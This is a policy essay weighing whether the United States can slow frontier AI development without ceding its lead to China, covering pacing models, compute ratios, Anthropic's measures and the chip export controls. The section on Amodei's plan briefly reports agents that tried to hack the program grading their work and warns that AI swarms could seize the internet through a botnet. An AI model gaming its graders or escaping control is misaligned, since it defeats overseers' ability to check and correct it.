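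A fixed ceiling does not slow American labs until they reach it, and then their pace drops to zero. From that point, a six-month lead lasts six months if f is 0 and 12 months if f is 0.5. China then passes the ceiling and, with no American progress left to copy, advances at a pace of 1 − f. A year after passing it, China is 12 months ahead in the first case and six in the second. Under pacing, the United States can speed up again whenever its lead gets too small, but under a ceiling it can do so only if the government is willing to raise the limit. A permanent ceiling on one country's labs eventually gives the other country the lead unless that country stops there too.

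In the same model, a limit that delays American progress by D months in total shortens the lead by (1 − f)D months. Lifland has estimated the delay from several limits, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates it for a 15% cap on the share of compute that companies spend on making models more capable. The table applies these estimates to a six-month lead.

| Limit on American labs | Estimated American delay | Lead left if f = 0 | Lead left if f = 0.5 |
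|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days | almost 6 months | almost 6 months |
| 14-day waiting period | about 4 weeks | about 5 months | about 5.5 months |
| 60–90-day waiting period | 3.5–5 months | 1–2.5 months | 3.5–4.25 months |
| 15% cap on compute for capability research, from January 2027 | about a year | none; China 6 months ahead | none; the two are level |

The estimates are rough and don't all measure the same thing. For the waiting periods, they measure the delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work. For the cap, they measure the delay until the "intelligence explosion", when AI self-improvement becomes very rapid. Lifland also assumes that a 60–90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, which he considers generous. All three forecasters want a slowdown, so they have no obvious motive to make the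 measures they favour look weak.

On these figures, "a gift to China" is a poor description of what Anthropic has done. Delaying its next pretraining run loses only days because the rest of its research continues. A 60–90-day wait would lose much more time, and the cap would use up the whole American lead even if half of China's progress came from copying. Larsen and Dean don't think even that year is enough, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

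Amodei faces a version of the same problem. In his September essay, he hopes for "even an extra year or two" to work on safety without the United States losing its lead. In the model, a six-month lead covers a one-year delay only if f is at least 0.5, and a two-year delay only if f is at least 0.75. If f is lower, he would have to slow China by other means as well, which is why he wants to keep the chip controls and crack down on distillation. If American labs could stop Chinese labs from copying them altogether, China's pace would fall to 1 − f however fast the United States moved. With f at 0.5, American labs could run at half speed without losing any of their lead.

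The model probably understates how quickly a slowdown would shrink the American lead, because it assumes that copying slows as soon as American progress does. A Chinese lab six months behind still has six months of existing American work to copy, and might continue at nearly full speed until it caught up. In that case, the lead in the half-speed example would last closer to 12 months than 24. But the model also overstates the effect of a slowdown by assuming that China can match full American speed, even though it has much less compute. If China's top speed were 80% of America's and it copied nothing, American labs could slow to 80% and keep their lead.

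### Whether the United States could catch up again

The claims that the lead is short and that a lost lead is hard to regain are hard to reconcile. The lead is short because Chinese labs have been good at following. If following is that easy, American labs should be able to do it too, and they would have more compute. They might also find it easier, since the best Chinese models have mostly been open-weight. An American lab that fell behind could download the leading model and study it directly, while a Chinese lab can study the best American models only through their outputs.

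Opponents of limits have to argue that the future will be unlike the past. Self-improvement could widen the gap faster than a follower can close it, as in the example of the model generations, and a Chinese lab that got far enough ahead would have good reason to stop publishing its weights. So the United States could probably recover a lead it lost early, but might not recover one it lost after AI had taken over most of the research. This is awkward for both sides of the debate, because a slowdown would also do the most for safety in that later period.

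### Accidents and forced pauses

Going at full speed can waste time too, because a training run can fail or an accident can lead the government to stop everyone at once. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) writes, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Parrack similarly holds that pacing may slow the United States little, if at all, overall.

Suppose an industry at full speed loses two months of every twelve in these ways, so its real pace is 0.83 of full speed. A more careful industry that runs at 0.8 and avoids the losses is only slightly slower. If China copies nothing and has no such losses, a six-month American lead lasts 36 months in the hurried case and 30 in the careful one.

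The numbers are invented, and an opponent can fairly reply that companies already pay for their own failed training runs. If going slower saved them time, they would do it without a law. The reply is weaker for forced pauses, because one company's accident can also halt its competitors, and no company has enough reason to guard against accidents that do so. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judges significant safety legislation unlikely before a major incident. A law that Congress writes in the weeks after a disaster could easily be harsher than one it writes now.

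These arguments don't hold for a drastic slowdown, though. An industry moving at half speed ends up well behind a hurried one, even after accidents set the hurried one back. Another common reply, that safety rules affect the race too little to matter, also fails here. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls the effect "so small that even the sign is uncertain". That is plausible for audits and incident reports, but it can't be true of a compute cap meant to delay progress by a year.

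### What "winning" means

These calculations all measure the lead in months, but none shows what a month is worth. In its July 2025 AI action plan, the Trump administration promised overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages to whichever country achieved dominance. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, objects that the plan treats AI as a contest with one finish line, and argues that neither country can achieve true dominance. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin also questions whether the first country to finish would gain a permanent advantage.

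The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the most extreme prize a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world. If the winner gets that, Bessent is right that nothing else would matter. Otherwise, for the United States, falling six months behind China might be more like losing first place in an industry, which is damaging but survivable.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what a country leads in, by how much and for how long. He calls the step from "China leads" to "China dominates" an "incomplete link chain", a term from competitive debate. He argues that a lead matters when it changes what one country can do to the other, for instance in a cyberattack, and that a slightly higher score on a general test doesn't do that. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, is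 blunter and compares Anthropic's beliefs about China to religious dogma.

Opponents of a slowdown don't agree on what winning means either. Leavy's two ways to win conflict, since a country that publishes its best weights gives its rival a copy. Bessent's position has a similar tension. He told Congress that Chinese companies distil American closed models and urged more American open-source AI in response, according to Revell's *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (2026). That response makes much more sense if winning means getting the world to build on American models than if it means reaching superintelligence first. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are competing on measures other than the frontier, so the two countries may be trying to win different things.

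A decent reply to all this is that if nobody knows what a lead is worth, and a lost one may be gone for good, a cautious government should try to keep it. But the same caution applies to losing control of AI. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish country. Bauschard sees a contradiction in Amodei, who warns that AI may escape human control but treats it as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. Amodei can answer that he expects Chinese labs to be more careless, but this helps only if American labs are in fact careful, which is harder when they are working at full speed.

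Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a slowdown cuts the chance of losing control by five percentage points and raises the chance of a Chinese lead by 20. The slowdown is worth doing only if a Chinese lead is less than a quarter as bad as losing control. People who agree on every estimate of the lead could still disagree about the policy. Someone who takes Bessent's words literally would consider the two outcomes almost equally bad and reject the slowdown, while someone who expects the United States to catch up within a year would gladly accept it.

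A large American lead has its own dangers. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if it thought American companies were close to human-level general AI, so as to act before the advantage became permanent. A war over Taiwan would also threaten the plants that make most of America's advanced AI chips.

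## The case that the United States can afford to slow down

Opponents of a slowdown measure the American lead in months and expect a delay to use it up. Supporters reply that chips matter more, because a country with far more compute can slow down for a while and still keep pace with its rival. Amodei proposed the policy in September, and in October Parrack tried to work out whether the United States could adopt it without losing too much ground to China.

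### What Amodei would do with the time

Amodei thinks the pause that some people called for in 2023 would have achieved little. The models of the day could not act coherently as agents, so researchers had few dangerous behaviours to study. He compares studying them to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are worth studying because they can deceive, cheat and attack computer networks. He believes another year or two of work on alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk of something going badly wrong.

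Amodei also thinks time is short. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents also tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. The first is to let outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, with much the same access as employees. They would report incidents and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. His precedent is bank supervisors who work alongside bank staff. The other steps depend on this one, because without the evaluators nobody outside a company could tell whether it had kept a promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and has since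 begun working with evaluators.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on how fast AI advances. Amodei warns that parts of this are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to slow down. In the third step, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

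The November essay turns much of this into a proposal for American law. Amodei lists five principles: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. For pacing, he would rather block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security than cap research compute, which is the option Lifland prefers.

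The speed limit is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. Amodei doesn't object to AI companies using models to write code that filters training data, which he says they have done for years. He uses the waiting period to separate that practice from the other extreme, in which a model might build its successor with no human involved, and the successor might do the same.

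He still rejects a complete stop, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic's own measures, the 14-day wait and the six-week delay to pretraining, are much milder than the law he wants. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors don't seem to have expected the measures to cost the company much.

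### Why he wants talks with China and stricter chip controls

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the September essay Amodei also urged the US government to end sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machinery to China, and to act against smuggling and against remote access to data centres abroad. The November rule on remote access has since met part of that request. In the second essay, Amodei backs three bills. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) identifies them as the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block exports of advanced chips to China.

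Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, so anything that slows China gives them more time. An agreement with China would have the same effect, because the American lead doesn't shrink if both sides slow down together. His calls for talks and for stricter controls are therefore consistent. He also welcomes the hotline for AI incidents that the White House has set up with Beijing.

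He made most of this argument in January 2025, in an essay on export controls and DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that had just released a model close to the American frontier. He wrote that the future depended on whether China could get millions of chips. He expected a "bipolar world" if it could, in which both countries had powerful AI and China might pull ahead by putting more talent and money into military uses. Otherwise, he expected a unipolar world, at least for a time. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) reproduces the passage.

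An interviewer for the newsletter ChinaTalk then asked how someone who had long warned against an AI race could support the controls. Amodei answered that the two positions "aren't really opposed", and that he worried about the United States and China being equally matched. A country that is well ahead can slow down without falling behind, but a country that is level with its rival can't. In 2025 he used this argument mainly as a reason to protect the American lead. The proposal to give up some of that lead by slowing down is new in 2026.

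Anthropic's paper on 2028 sets out two scenarios along the same lines. In one, the United States and its allies defend their lead in compute, which Anthropic calls "the most important ingredient" for frontier models. In the other, they let China catch up. The company thinks safety talks with China are more likely in the first scenario, presumably because a country with little hope of winning a race has more to gain from ending it.

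China could also refuse to negotiate with a country that is trying to hold it back. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily, 2026) quotes the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who finds it contradictory to seek cooperation while trying to widen the lead. It also quotes a Tsinghua University researcher who points out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models and would gain from restrictions on them. Anthropic does have that commercial interest, but Parrack and others who don't sell models have reached similar conclusions.

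Timing is a bigger difficulty. Amodei says that his measures would slow China "enough to widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", but he expects the dangerous swarm within a year. Export controls do not remove the chips China already has, so their effect grows only gradually, as those chips age and American data centres expand. For the first year or so, American labs that slowed down would have to rely on the advantage they already have.

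### How much faster a lab with more chips can work

Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks only how it would affect American security. He puts the ratio of American to Chinese compute at 9 to 1. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated a lower ratio of about 6.4 to 1, with 77% of capacity for the United States and 12% for China, while Astral Codex Ten put it higher, at 10 to 1.

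A national ratio does not show how fast any one lab can work, because many companies share a country's chips and use most of them for other things. Parrack compares a leading American lab with a Chinese counterpart and estimates that the American lab has about 3.5 times the compute. This ratio depends heavily on which labs are compared. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

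Parrack estimates that a lab with 3.5 times as much compute as another does research about 1.9 times as fast, provided the two labs have equally good models. The speedup is less than 3.5 because each additional chip helps less than the one before. If two labs each have 70 ideas to test, a lab that can run ten experiments at a time needs seven rounds, while one that can run 35 needs two. But researchers think of many good ideas only after seeing the results of earlier tests, and the lab with more chips can't test those ideas any sooner. It will also use some of its extra chips on less promising ideas, since it would have tested the best ones anyway.

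Two simple rules give roughly Parrack's figure. Under one, research speed grows with the square root of compute:

√3.5 ≈ 1.87

Under the other, a third of the work takes the same time however many chips a lab has, and the rest speeds up in proportion to compute:

1 / (1/3 + (2/3)/3.5) ≈ 1.91

The two rules diverge at higher compute ratios. With nine times the compute, a lab works 3 times as fast under the first rule and about 2.5 times as fast under the second, which never allows more than a threefold gain. The difference matters because Parrack expects compute to convert more fully into speed as AI does more of the research. Extra chips would then supply extra researchers, but they would still have to wait for long experiments to finish.

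Even if the American lab is only 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart, it has a lot of room to slow down. It could match the Chinese lab's speed by using the same amount of compute, which is 29% of its own. If it used twice as much as the Chinese lab, or 57% of its own, it would work about 1.4 times as fast under the square-root rule. Its lead would still grow, and the other 43% of its compute would be free for safety and security work.

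If Chinese labs move at only 1/1.9, or 53%, of American full speed, American labs could slow to about half speed without losing any of their lead. The same ratio implies that American labs at full speed should now be gaining almost six months on China every year, yet after several years with more compute they are still only a few months ahead.

Chinese labs may have made up the difference by getting more out of each chip, or by copying a good deal of American work. Epoch AI raises the possibility that labs short of compute can keep up through distillation and talented staff. The 1.9 figure may also be too high for research that people still mostly direct. If copying is the main reason, American labs will get the full benefit of their extra chips only once they stop the copying. Parrack accepts much of this. He calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it by distilling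 models or stealing weights, and he would use some of the time gained by pacing to secure the labs.

### How much compute would be left over

Parrack's other argument holds even if American research is no faster. If both countries had equally good models, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies. He imagines it deploying several AI defenders for every AI attacker China sends, with enough left over to outnumber China everywhere else.

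He also says that the United States could have about 17 times China's compute for running AI. This assumes that the United States has 9 units of compute in total and China has 1. If China uses half of its compute for research, it has 0.5 units left for everything else. If the United States also uses 0.5 units for research, it has 8.5 left, which is 17 times as much.

The arithmetic is right, but the ratio rises from 9 to 17 mainly because China halves the compute it has for other uses, while the American amount hardly changes. If China put only a fifth of its compute into research and the United States put in the same amount, the ratio would be 11.

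The figure also assumes that the whole American industry uses only as much compute for research as the whole of China. Parrack describes each American frontier lab matching China's research, which takes more compute because the labs compete and repeat much of each other's work. If n labs each use 0.5, the ratio is (9 − 0.5n)/0.5, or 18 − n. The table gives the ratio for one, three and five labs. It also shows how the ratio changes if each lab uses twice as much compute for research as China, and if the compute ratio is 6.4, as RAND estimates.

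| American labs | Each matches China's research, ratio 9 | Each spends twice as much, ratio 9 | Each matches China's research, ratio 6.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 16 | 11.8 |
| 3 | 15 | 12 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 13 | 8 | 7.8 |

Parrack describes nine as roughly a minimum. That holds as long as no more than nine American labs match China's research, but it can fail if they try to exceed it, as the five labs in the third column do. The United States would still have several times more compute for running AI in every case shown, so this part of the argument is more reliable than the estimate of research speed. It is less clear how much the extra copies would help. A ninth AI programmer on a project probably adds less than the first did, and an attacker may need to find only one vulnerability that nine defenders have missed.

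### How much time each measure would cost

Lifland estimated how long each measure would delay two milestones: AI that can do all AI research as well as the best human researchers, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

In Lifland's forecasting model, postponing pretraining by six weeks sets Anthropic back only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the setback. Anthropic's researchers should have better methods by January than they had in November, so the AI model they start training late should also be better.

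The waiting periods would cause longer delays. A 14-day wait, if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

A waiting period causes a longer delay as AI gets better at research, which helps explain why the second milestone is delayed more. Suppose the next model needs six months of work at the current speed, and a newly finished model would let researchers work 1.5 times as fast. If they can use it immediately, they need four months. If they have to wait three months, they do half the work at the old speed and the other half in two months, so they need five months, one month longer. If the new model tripled their speed, the same wait would delay them by two months, because they would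 need four months instead of two.

These estimates are medians from wide ranges, and they assume stricter rules than Amodei has proposed. Lifland applies the 60 to 90 day delay to every small improvement, while Amodei would apply it only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". Under his version, a lab could avoid much of the delay by improving its model in many small steps, unless the agency counted the steps together. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait only as an experiment.

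For now, Anthropic's measures can set the United States back very little, because they bind only one company. If Anthropic fell behind, the country's lead would still be at least as long as that of the next-best American lab. A law would slow every American lab, and if Chinese labs could match full American speed, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up most of a six-month lead. If Parrack's figure of 1.9 is right and American labs otherwise ran at full speed, they would regain that time in seven to eleven months.

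The estimates are more troubling for the safety side of Amodei's plan. He hopes for an extra year or two, but even on Lifland's generous assumptions, Amodei's waiting period provides five months at most. The rest would have to come from a longer wait or from blocking models that reach the thresholds, and either would use up more of the lead. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough anyway, and his group wants an international deal. It would settle for slowing down as far as the American lead allows only if Beijing refused.

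### If China pools its chips or gets ahead

One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China could pool its compute and the United States couldn't. This would weaken the estimate of research speed most. Suppose China merged four labs, each with 1/3.5 of the leading American lab's compute. The merged lab would have 1.14 times as much compute as the American one and, with equally good models, would work slightly faster. The United States would still have nine times as much compute as China, but it would be divided among American companies.

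Parrack holds that an American lab could match half of China's compute with a small fraction of its own. The fraction depends on the lab's size. A lab with a fifth of all American compute would need 28% of its chips, while a lab with a tenth would need 56%, which is not a small fraction, and customers are already using many of those chips. The US government could help by letting labs share research or by directing chips to one of them, although the law makes even the milder coordination in Amodei's second step difficult. China would also have trouble pooling its compute, because it would have to combine different kinds of chips in different cities, run by companies that have been competing.

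Another objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident, because governments can measure a lead only roughly and a Chinese lab might keep its best model secret. If that happened, the United States could use its compute advantage to run many more copies of a slightly worse model, and it could return to full speed to catch up. At 1.9 times China's pace, it would make up a three-month deficit in a little over three months.

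That recovery is slower than it looks, because the 1.9 figure applies only when both sides have equally good models. A lab that has fallen behind also has weaker models to help with its research, which would matter a great deal once AI does most of that work.

*The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (AEI, 2026), by the historian Hal Brands, also argues that the United States can slow down without losing its lead, but adds the condition that Washington seriously pursue matching restraint from China.

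### If the chip controls fail

Parrack's remaining objection is that the United States might slow down and then find that its export controls had failed. This is the most serious objection, because almost every reply to the others relies on the United States having more chips. On Parrack's own figures, if Chinese compute doubled relative to American compute, the leading American lab would have 1.75 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart and, by the square-root rule, would work about 1.3 times as fast. If Chinese compute tripled, the American lab would be only 8% faster, and the United States as a whole would have three times as much compute as China.

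China could gain compute through lawful purchases, smuggling, rented data centres or its own factories. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that Chinese chipmakers will stay behind for years because they lack the best lithography machines, but warns that mediocre enforcement of export controls could still let China build up a significant supply of compute. In testimony to the Senate, Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic similarly called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

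A slowdown would make such a failure more damaging. American labs would have given up some of their lead in model quality because they were relying on their lead in compute, and they could end up with neither. Congress or a company can lift a limit on AI development in weeks, but that would not recover chips already running in Chinese data centres. Smuggled chips are a particular problem because American officials might not learn how many there were until the slowdown had used up the months they needed to respond.

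## The case against the chip controls

Parrack worries that the chip controls might fail, but he and Amodei want to keep them. Other people want fewer controls or none, for very different reasons. Chip companies and some White House advisers want China to keep buying American technology. Several economists and think tanks argue that the controls build up Chinese chipmakers, leave American companies with less money for research and provoke retaliation. Others fear that the controls could lead to war or end any chance of working with China on AI safety.

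### Keeping China on American chips

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said in 2025 that he measures American success by market share, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*. By that measure the controls have gone badly. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called them "a failure" in May 2025. By then, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). By October Huang put it at zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). He wants the United States to offer China "the most competitive chips we can" (Fortune, 2025).

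The argument depends largely on software. Many AI programmers use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its own chips. If Chinese labs can buy those chips, they will keep writing for CUDA, and each new program will make it harder to switch to Huawei's. Their open-weight models will also run best on American hardware wherever people download them. If the labs can't buy Nvidia's chips, they will build their software and models for Huawei's instead.

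Some critics of the controls would still keep some limits on sales. Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's competitor AMD, told the same Axios conference that the United States should control the most advanced chips but get the rest of its technology "out into the world".

The argument depends on China being willing to buy. When Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", officials in Beijing took offence and told companies not to buy the H20, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). China's internet regulator then banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. By the time Huang reported a share of zero, Washington had agreed to license the H20, but Beijing was refusing to buy it. BGR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent' Market* similarly describes the Chinese government as Nvidia's next big obstacle after the H200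 decision.

China's dependence on American chips also has to be worth more to the United States than the compute China gains by buying them. The dependence gives Washington leverage only if Washington is prepared to cut China off, and every threat to do so gives Chinese companies another reason to stop relying on American chips. Nvidia's market share can also rise while the American lead in compute shrinks. If the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, selling China another unit raises Nvidia's share but cuts the compute ratio from 9 to 4.5. Amodei told the conference that selling these chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country".

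Huang has an obvious commercial interest here. The senators who questioned him on 3 December 2026 were concerned with smuggling as well as lawful sales (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### Whether the controls build up China's chip industry

Critics also argue that these lost sales make China more self-reliant. Chinese companies that can't get Nvidia chips buy Chinese ones, which gives Huawei and its competitors more money for engineers and more customers to learn from. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection that domestic companies would supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours minimal controls, said in 2025 that the controls had made Huawei a stronger competitor and cost its American suppliers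 $33 billion in sales between 2021 and 2024.

Economists have tested whether controls make Chinese companies innovate more, with conflicting results. The best evidence for the critics comes from a 2007 American rule on civilian goods with military uses. BIS drafted a list of 77 product categories and then dropped 18. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese importers of the 59 controlled products with companies that had imported only the 18 dropped ones. The importers of controlled products raised their research spending by 49% and their patent applications by 41% relative to the others. Their Chinese suppliers filed more than four times as many patents related to the controlled products.

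The comparison is imperfect. BIS dropped products partly because they had limited military use or were available elsewhere, so the two groups of importers may have differed in other ways. Even with the extra research, the affected companies' imports of controlled products from all countries fell by 55%.

*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite for the Entity List. The study matched 182 Chinese companies on the list with similar companies that were not on it. After a listing, a company's patent applications fell by about 10%, or by 14% when adjusted for quality. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors.

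Both results could be right, because losing a supplier gives a company a reason to invent a substitute, while losing research partners makes it worse at inventing. The chip controls mainly take away goods, as the 2007 rule did, which supports the critics' case.

Other studies of the Entity List also disagree about its effect on research spending. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no increase in listed companies' research spending between 2015 and 2022. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* found increases in both research spending and patents among companies on mainland stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022. The effect on company size is clearer. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, estimate that a listing reduces a company's revenue by 58% and its workforce by 33%, but does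 not make it significantly less solvent. They work for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

None of these studies measures AI chips, and more patents or research spending do not guarantee working processors. The self-reliance argument holds only if the extra effort produces chips in quantity, which the equipment controls are meant to prevent. Even analysts quoted in Chinese state media see limits. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published in the Global Times, quotes one who says that a long halt to H200 shipments could speed up the move to Chinese chips for running models. But Xiang Ligang, the commentator who called Amodei's plan contradictory, told the newspaper that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time" and named advanced lithography machines as the remaining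 bottleneck.

Defenders of the controls also reply that China wanted its own chips long before October 2022. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made chips a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan a year later. Phenomenal World, though critical of the controls, describes an aggressive push for self-sufficiency after 2017. But Chinese companies didn't have to share that ambition, and they overwhelmingly bought Nvidia's chips while they could. Liu and colleagues found that the response to the 2007 rule came mostly from companies the state didn't own. The chip controls probably had a similar effect, giving private companies a commercial reason to join a programme the state had already begun.

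### What the controls cost American companies

American chipmakers pay for research out of sales, and China is their largest foreign market. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* describes the worst case as a "death spiral", in which lost sales reduce research, less research makes products less competitive, and sales fall further.

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) estimates the effects of an extreme case, in which American chip companies lost all their Chinese sales in 2024. Their revenue would have fallen by about $77 billion. They spend 17.7% of revenue on research, so ITIF expects research spending to fall by about $14 billion, or roughly a quarter. But this scenario covers every kind of chip, including the memory in phones and the sensors in cars, and the actual controls cover far less. If companies lost only a tenth of their Chinese revenue, research spending would fall by about $1 billion.

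ITIF's model also gives little support to the self-reliance argument. Only about $9 billion of the $77 billion would go to companies in mainland China. Most of the rest would go to companies in South Korea, Europe, Taiwan and Japan, assuming the United States did not use its foreign direct product rule to block their sales.

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) measured what happened to American companies after BIS put their Chinese customers on its restricted lists. Over the three years before and after a listing, they compared each supplier with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, while their capital spending did not change significantly.

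The suppliers also lost business that the law still allowed. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, probably because they feared those customers would resell to listed ones. They found no new customers in the United States or allied countries to replace them. In the weeks after a listing, suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5% relative to the market, a loss of about $130 billion across 156 companies. The listed Chinese companies found new suppliers at home and bought more from existing ones in other countries.

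These are real costs, but the share-price data end in 2022, so the study provides little evidence about the AI chip controls. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* covers the next two years for 30 leading chip companies. Those affected by the October 2022 controls raised research spending by 68%, compared with 27% for the others. The affected companies were the ones selling to AI data centres, and very fast growth in demand there, not the controls, drove the increase. They might have spent even more if they had sold more to China.

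The contrast suggests that the revenue argument holds when suppliers can't replace their Chinese customers, as was the case for those that Crosignani and colleagues studied. A company that can sell every chip it makes can easily replace them, so a control changes who gets the chips but hardly affects revenue. BIS seems to have had a chip shortage in mind in January 2026, when it required H200 exporters to show that American customers wouldn't go short. If the AI boom ends, the revenue argument will be much stronger.

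### How China used its rare earths

China has answered American controls with its own controls on minerals. On 3 December 2024, the day after the Biden administration restricted high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips, optical equipment and ammunition. Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, gave Beijing more power because China refines over 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

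China responded to Trump's tariffs in April 2025 by requiring licences to export seven rare earths. They include dysprosium and terbium, which are used in the high-performance magnets in electric cars and missiles. Within weeks some carmakers ran short of magnets and stopped production lines. Washington retaliated in late May by restricting chip-design software, then lifted the restriction in early July after Beijing agreed to resume rare-earth exports. That month the administration promised licences for the H20 chip, which Lutnick said was part of the deal on magnets.

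Much the same happened in the autumn. At the end of September, BIS's rule on subsidiaries added more than 20,000 companies to the Entity List, according to The Wire China (2025). Ten days later, China announced controls on five more rare earths and claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does over foreign-made chips. After Trump and Xi met on 30 October, each side suspended its new measures for a year, but China's licensing requirements from April stayed in force.

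In November 2026 the two governments formally extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). China's part covers industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology as well as rare earths, and Beijing is still negotiating a broader trade deal, according to *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (Business Standard, 2026).

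Rare earths therefore helped China get rid of the software restriction, the block on the H20 and, for now, the rule on subsidiaries. All three were recent, and the older controls on the best chips, memory and equipment survived. The truce also did not stop BIS from issuing the remote-access rule a week after the extension. China's Commerce Ministry objected to the rule, as Tao reports, but Beijing did not bring back its mineral controls. Instead it extended its suspension of restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

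A defender of the controls can point out that China's first rare-earth restrictions of 2025 were a response to tariffs, so China would have this leverage even if the United States dropped every chip control. The self-reliance argument also applies to minerals. China's cuts to its rare-earth export quotas in 2010 encouraged new supply and innovation in other countries, according to research that Liu and colleagues cite. Yet China still dominates refining 16 years later. That is bad for American manufacturers, but it also suggests that a country can keep its control of a bottleneck for a long time after others start looking for alternatives, and the same may be true of advanced chipmaking.

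### The risk of war and the loss of cooperation

The Cairo Review's essay makes these economic objections too, but its author is more worried about conflict. If Chinese leaders come to share the American belief that the first country to reach human-level AI gains a decisive advantage, and see the controls as an attempt to make them lose, they have a reason to act first. They might use cyberattacks or force against American data centres, or move against Taiwan. Neither government can be sure how close the other is to human-level AI, so either might act on a false alarm.

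Beijing would attack for this reason only if it believed in the decisive advantage, thought it was about to lose, and expected an attack to help. The author himself doubts that Chinese officials have thought the idea through. Much of the danger comes from the American lead, which would probably exist without the controls, though it might be smaller. Amodei considers evenly matched rivals more dangerous. But the controls may raise the risk of a war over Taiwan more directly, because China has less to lose from the destruction of TSMC's factories if it can't buy their best chips.

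The essay also blames the controls for blocking cooperation on safety. It argues that worldwide safety rules cannot work without China, and that the controls give Beijing little reason to trust American proposals. American blacklists have already made it harder for some Chinese AI organisations to attend international conferences. The essay suggests easing controls on chips used to run AI as a way to build trust, and quotes Amodei's 2017 warning that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

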